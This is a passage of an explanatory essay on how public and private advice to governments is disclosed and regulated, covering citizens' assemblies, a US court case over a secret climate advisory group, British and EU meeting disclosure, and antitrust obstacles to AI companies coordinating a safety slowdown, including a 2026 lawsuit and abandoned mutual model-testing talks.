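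Opening the sessions to the public is risky because participants may perform for the audience and do their bargaining over dinner. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge, used a helpful compromise. It broadcast the speeches by experts and campaigners but kept the citizens' small-group discussions private. The assembly recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters approved removing the constitutional ban.

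The assembly's success owed a lot to the referendum, which let the whole electorate make the final decision. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had no such guarantee. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but rejected or weakened many. In 2021 the 150 members gave the government's response an average mark of about 3.3 out of 10. A citizens' assembly has no more power than an informal elite meeting unless a government has agreed to act on its advice.

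Nor do ordinary citizens always want stricter rules than experts do. In 2022 most members of a British citizens' jury, all of whom had personal experience of genetic conditions, thought the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious conditions. (A jury of people without that experience might have decided differently.)

Jasanoff and her co-authors distrust public consultation exercises because organisers usually fix the questions beforehand and consult people only once. In *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (2019), Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha wanted scientists to examine their own practices continually, together with other scholars and people from varied social, political and religious backgrounds. A related article by Saha and others proposed a global observatory for gene editing, "not to supply policy advice, but to make deliberation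 more robust and inclusive". The observatory would avoid the problem of consulting people only once, but an institution that gives governments no advice may have trouble showing that it has changed what they do.

### The Climate Working Group

US law requires some groups that advise the government to work openly. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the president or a federal agency sets up a group, or uses one under its control, to get collective advice. The group must have balanced viewpoints and hold public meetings, as S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025) explained. Officials must also announce meetings in advance and make the group's records available.

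In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists to write a report on climate change. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026), their July report broke with the scientific consensus and questioned the severity of global warming. The Environmental Protection Agency used the report in its attempt to repeal the "endangerment finding", its official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare, which is the basis for federal climate rules. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the law in August, arguing that the group had worked in secret.

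The government replied that the scientists fell under an exception for groups that meet officials only to "exchange facts or information". Judge William Young rejected this defence on 17 September, according to *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). But he found no irreparable injury and refused a preliminary injunction, according to *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (Mealey's, 2025).

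The Justice Department later stopped contesting the violation. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reported that Judge Young gave the Energy Department two weeks to hand over the group's records. On 30 January 2026, he declared that the department had broken the law. According to the journalist Lisa Friedman, the Energy Department had not denied that it failed to hold open meetings or to assemble a balance of viewpoints.

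The plaintiffs had wanted more than a declaration, and in a brief that January the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) argued that the court had to set aside the department's unlawful actions. By then the department had disbanded the group, and the report had been public for six months. The lawsuit did reveal the group's electronic communications, and according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Judge Rules Department Of Energy’s Climate Working Group Was Illegal*, Young thought this had essentially defeated the attempt to hide them. In this case, the law did little to prevent secret advice, but it produced the kind of records that historians of private meetings rarely get.

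The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to most informal elite meetings. It does not cover advice to Congress, so senators could legally hold their closed AI forums in 2023. It also does not cover people who advise an official individually. In 2005 a federal appeals court let Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force keep its records secret, ruling that outsiders count as members of an official committee only if they have a vote or a veto. The act probably does not cover company chiefs who bring the president their own promises, as six did in September 2026. It would be more likely to apply if Trump appointed outside experts to the AI safety board he has considered.

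### Disclosure in Britain and Europe

Britain and the European Union mainly disclose who met whom, and say much less about the advice that officials received.

| System | Whom it covers | What the public learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US advisory committee law | Groups that give the president or an agency collective advice | Members, meetings and records | Individual advice, advice to Congress and most private forums |
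| British departmental lists | Ministers and the most senior officials | The date, the organisation and a few words about the purpose | Text messages and most party-political or social contacts |
| European Commission rules | Commissioners, their advisers and senior officials | The date, the organisation and the subject | Chance and social encounters, and most lobbying of national governments |

British departments have published lists of ministers' meetings since 2010, usually every three months. The Greensill affair exposed gaps in disclosure. In 2019 David Cameron, the former prime minister, took his employer, the financier Lex Greensill, to a private drink with the health secretary. In 2020 he texted Rishi Sunak, then the chancellor, to ask for help for Greensill's company, and the lists would not have revealed those messages. Cameron did not have to register as a lobbyist either, because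 the register covers only consultants who lobby for clients. In 2023 the government promised a single searchable database and wider coverage of senior officials.

The public would learn little about an informal elite meeting from even a complete entry in the lists. If a department recorded that its minister had gone to Dumfries House "to discuss AI", people would know that he was there but not what any company had asked him for.

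The European Commission publishes more quickly, normally within two weeks. In 2025 it extended the rules from its leaders to all its managers and began requiring minutes. But its original rules defined a meeting as a "bilateral encounter", which fits a lobbyist's appointment much better than a weekend conference with 50 guests. In May 2025 an EU court also ruled that the Commission had not properly justified refusing a journalist access to private texts between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer.

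### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies face a different legal problem when they meet each other. An AI company can legally slow down on its own, but it risks losing customers to competitors that don't. An agreement would remove that risk, but section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly can harm customers, just as an agreement to raise prices can.

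Regulators have seen companies abuse such agreements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would be slowing down to reduce harm, but that aim may not protect them in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

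On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they asked for an injunction and damages of three times their losses.

The plaintiffs' case begins with an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on 12 September. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with it the same day. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed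 that OpenAI and two of its rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun working together some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent.

The antitrust complaint against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google cites no leaked emails or minutes. It describes the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety fears are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

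The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty will probably be proving an agreement. Three executives can endorse an essay without promising each other anything. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, but Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) described the companies' work together as steps to address safety issues, which need not include releasing models later. No ruling is known. Whatever the court decides, the case gives executives a reason to say less in public, because the plaintiffs built it almost entirely from executives' public statements.

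### Who wants a waiver?

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already tried to use the annual defence bill to exempt AI companies from antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026), published a month before Amodei's essay, supported a more modest bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Warning rivals about a new hacking technique is much easier to defend than a joint slowdown, because it restricts nobody's products.

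The Trump administration was hostile to AI companies' bid for an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for something narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson, the FTC chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Critics of large technology companies shared his doubt. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

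Most competition experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One pointed to the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Another worried that if officials once accepted safety as an excuse for suppressing competition, companies would soon cite other social goals too.

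Guidance such as a business review letter describes what the department intends to do, but it does not bind courts or stop customers from suing. The September plaintiffs could have sued even if the companies had held such a letter. Only a law can give companies firm protection from private lawsuits, which is a fair argument for a narrow exemption.

The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement approved by the government. The government used this procedure to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it for a slowdown would require an administration willing to sponsor one, and Trump's is not. The lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate on less ambitious work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

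### The mutual tests that almost happened

Two of the companies being sued have already cooperated on safety without a waiver. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly available models for invented facts and unintended behaviour. Both published the results that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

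In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again, this time under a binding contract, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese financial news site's summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, said the proposed terms would let each company search the other's models for flaws and dangers, but only models already on sale, and require it to promise not to keep the other's data.

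The talks got as far as drafting a contract before the companies dropped the idea "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suggested that a company would not want to show a rival where its models fail, or let the rival use their answers to train a cheaper imitation. This explanation would be stronger if the deal had covered unreleased models, since a rival can already learn a good deal from a model on sale. Ehsan also quoted Musk's remark that a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had warned that it was unsafe. A written warning would help anyone who later sued the company.

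Competition law is a less likely reason, because neither company would have promised to delay or withdraw anything under the reported terms, and the 2025 tests had gone ahead without an exemption.
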